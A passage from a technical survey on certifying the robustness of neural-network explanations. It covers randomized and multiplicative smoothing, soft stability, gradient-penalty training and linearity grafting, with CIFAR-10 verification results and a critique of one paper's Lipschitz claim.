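The guarantee covers every change within R, but it depends on p, which is estimated from samples, so in practice it holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Wicker and colleagues call smoothing certificates statistically sound rather than wholly sound for this reason. The guarantee also applies to the majority decision, not to the original network.

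*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends this idea to heatmaps by treating them as a segmentation task, in which every pixel gets its own label, such as important or unimportant. The smoothed map gives each pixel the label it receives most often across noisy copies of the image. A certificate guarantees that the pixel keeps this label under every change to the image within the radius. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map, which may differ from the map that the explanation method gives for the original image.

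Certifying each pixel of a 50,176-pixel map separately at 99.9% confidence could produce about 50 wrong certificates on average. A claim about the whole map therefore needs higher confidence for each pixel, which requires more samples.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) notes that an existing theorem for smoothing structured outputs applies to attributions, but that its bound is too loose to be meaningful. The paper uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise. It limits the Euclidean size of changes to the input rather than the change to each pixel. Under per-pixel limits, smoothing radii shrink as the number of pixels grows.

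In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) hide all features except those that a method such as LIME or SHAP selects, then ask whether the predicted class stays the same as hidden features are revealed. Additive noise doesn't suit this question, so their method multiplies features by random zeros and ones.

Suppose this random masking keeps each revealed feature with probability λ, and the smoothed classifier averages the class scores over the masks. Revealing one more feature then changes the input under only a fraction λ of the masks. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so each class's average changes by at most λ, and the gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most 2λ. Revealing up to r features therefore can't change the predicted class if the original gap is larger than 2λr.

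With a gap of 0.65, the guarantee covers one additional feature for λ = 0.25 and six for λ = 0.05. But at λ = 0.05 the classifier receives only 5% of the revealed features, which will usually reduce both its accuracy and the gap.

This guarantee can hold with certainty, because the argument requires each feature to survive with probability λ but doesn't require the features to survive independently. For λ = 1/4, one can divide the features into four groups and evaluate the classifier on one group at a time. Each feature then survives in exactly one of the four masks, so four evaluations give the exact average. The guarantee still applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't cover decisions made with the original network.

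Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticise existing certificates for requiring heavily smoothed classifiers and often covering very few changes. They propose soft stability, the probability that the class stays the same when one reveals a random selection of additional features. One can estimate this probability for any model by querying it, so the original network doesn't need smoothing. Testing 738 random selections is enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, however many features the input has.

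Soft stability is a weaker claim than the guarantee from multiplicative smoothing. Suppose 100 image patches are hidden and revealing only one of them would change the predicted class. Soft stability for one additional patch is then 99%, because a randomly chosen patch preserves the class 99% of the time, but a guarantee for every possible patch fails. Taking more samples makes the estimate of that rate more reliable, which is what the 95% confidence measures, but doesn't raise the rate itself.

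Jin and colleagues also find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better than the heavier smoothing used in earlier certificates. A user who accepts a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one can therefore explain the original network or a slightly different one.

### Training for tighter bounds

A network's owner can also train it to have narrower gradient bounds. Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the gradient intervals to the usual training loss. This penalty is zero for an input only if the gradient is provably constant over the perturbation set, which makes the network exactly linear there. On a toy dataset with two curved classes, a very strong penalty produced a classifier with a straight boundary.

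Training with the gradient penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the radius used in training. It fell by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on images of skin conditions and 20% on images of blood cells. For the blood cells, the share of explanations that Wicker and colleagues could certify against changes to the input rose from 0% to 73%. Training for robust predictions also narrowed the gradient bounds, but left them about a hundred times wider than the gradient penalty did.

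Wicker and colleagues tested whether the resulting gradients are also more informative. They altered the training labels in two financial datasets to make models discriminate by a sensitive feature, then measured that feature's share of the total gradient. The bias showed much more clearly in the gradients of networks trained with the penalty than in those of networks trained without it. But each training method produces a different model, so the result doesn't show that gradients of existing networks can reveal bias equally well.

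Linearity grafting reduces the number of undecided units by replacing selected ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, with a learnable slope γ and constant ω. *Linearity Grafting* (2022) introduced it to make verification easier. In the two-feature network, one could replace ReLU(x2 − 0.6) with 0.4·x2, its upper linear bound on the unit square. The output becomes 0.5 + 0.2·x1 − 0.8·x2, whose gradient is (0.2, −0.8) everywhere. But some predictions change. At (0.5, 0.8), the original network returns 0.2, a "yes", and the new one returns −0.04, a "no".

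The 2022 method mainly replaces units that are often undecided but matter little to the output. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead replace undecided units that have both a wide interval and a large outgoing weight, since these loosen the bounds most. They then retrain the network on adversarial images. A further version also penalizes undecided units and removes some small weights.

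The table gives their results for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Verified accuracy is the share of 1,000 test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class under all changes of up to 2/255 per colour value.

| Network and method | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Undecided units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B, adversarial training | 80.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% |
| CNN-B, 2022 grafting | 73.5% | 48.1% | 5.4% |
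| CNN-B, Han and Kim | 73.2% | 51.6% | 5.1% |
| CNN-B, Han and Kim with penalty | 71.1% | 52.0% | 3.8% |
| ConvHuge, adversarial training | 89.6% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| ConvHuge, 2022 grafting | 78.7% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| ConvHuge, Han and Kim | 79.6% | 32.3% | 8.8% |
| ConvHuge, Han and Kim with penalty | 68.9% | 51.4% | 1.2% |

Grafting made it possible to verify about half of the predictions of ConvHuge, a network with 17 million parameters. But the network's ordinary accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, to below that of the smaller CNN-B. On MNIST, Han and Kim's method did worse than the 2022 method in both ordinary and verified accuracy.

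Han and Kim also report the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change near an input. For CNN-B, it fell from 65.95 with adversarial training to 16.63 with grafting and the penalty. Choosing the units that their criterion ranks lowest gave 17.49, so the choice of units contributed little in this test, although their theory predicts that it should matter.

They also claim, too broadly, that replacing an undecided ReLU with a linear function whose slope is at most 1 can't increase the local Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so its constant is 0, but replacing the first ReLU with 0.5·x gives a function with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.5. The claim is safer for simple upper bounds that count every undecided ReLU as having a slope of 1.

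A small Lipschitz constant limits the gradient's size but not how much the gradient varies, so it doesn't by itself make a gradient explanation reliable. Grafting should also reduce the variation, since a linear unit has the same slope at every input, but Han and Kim didn't measure gradient ranges or test explanations.
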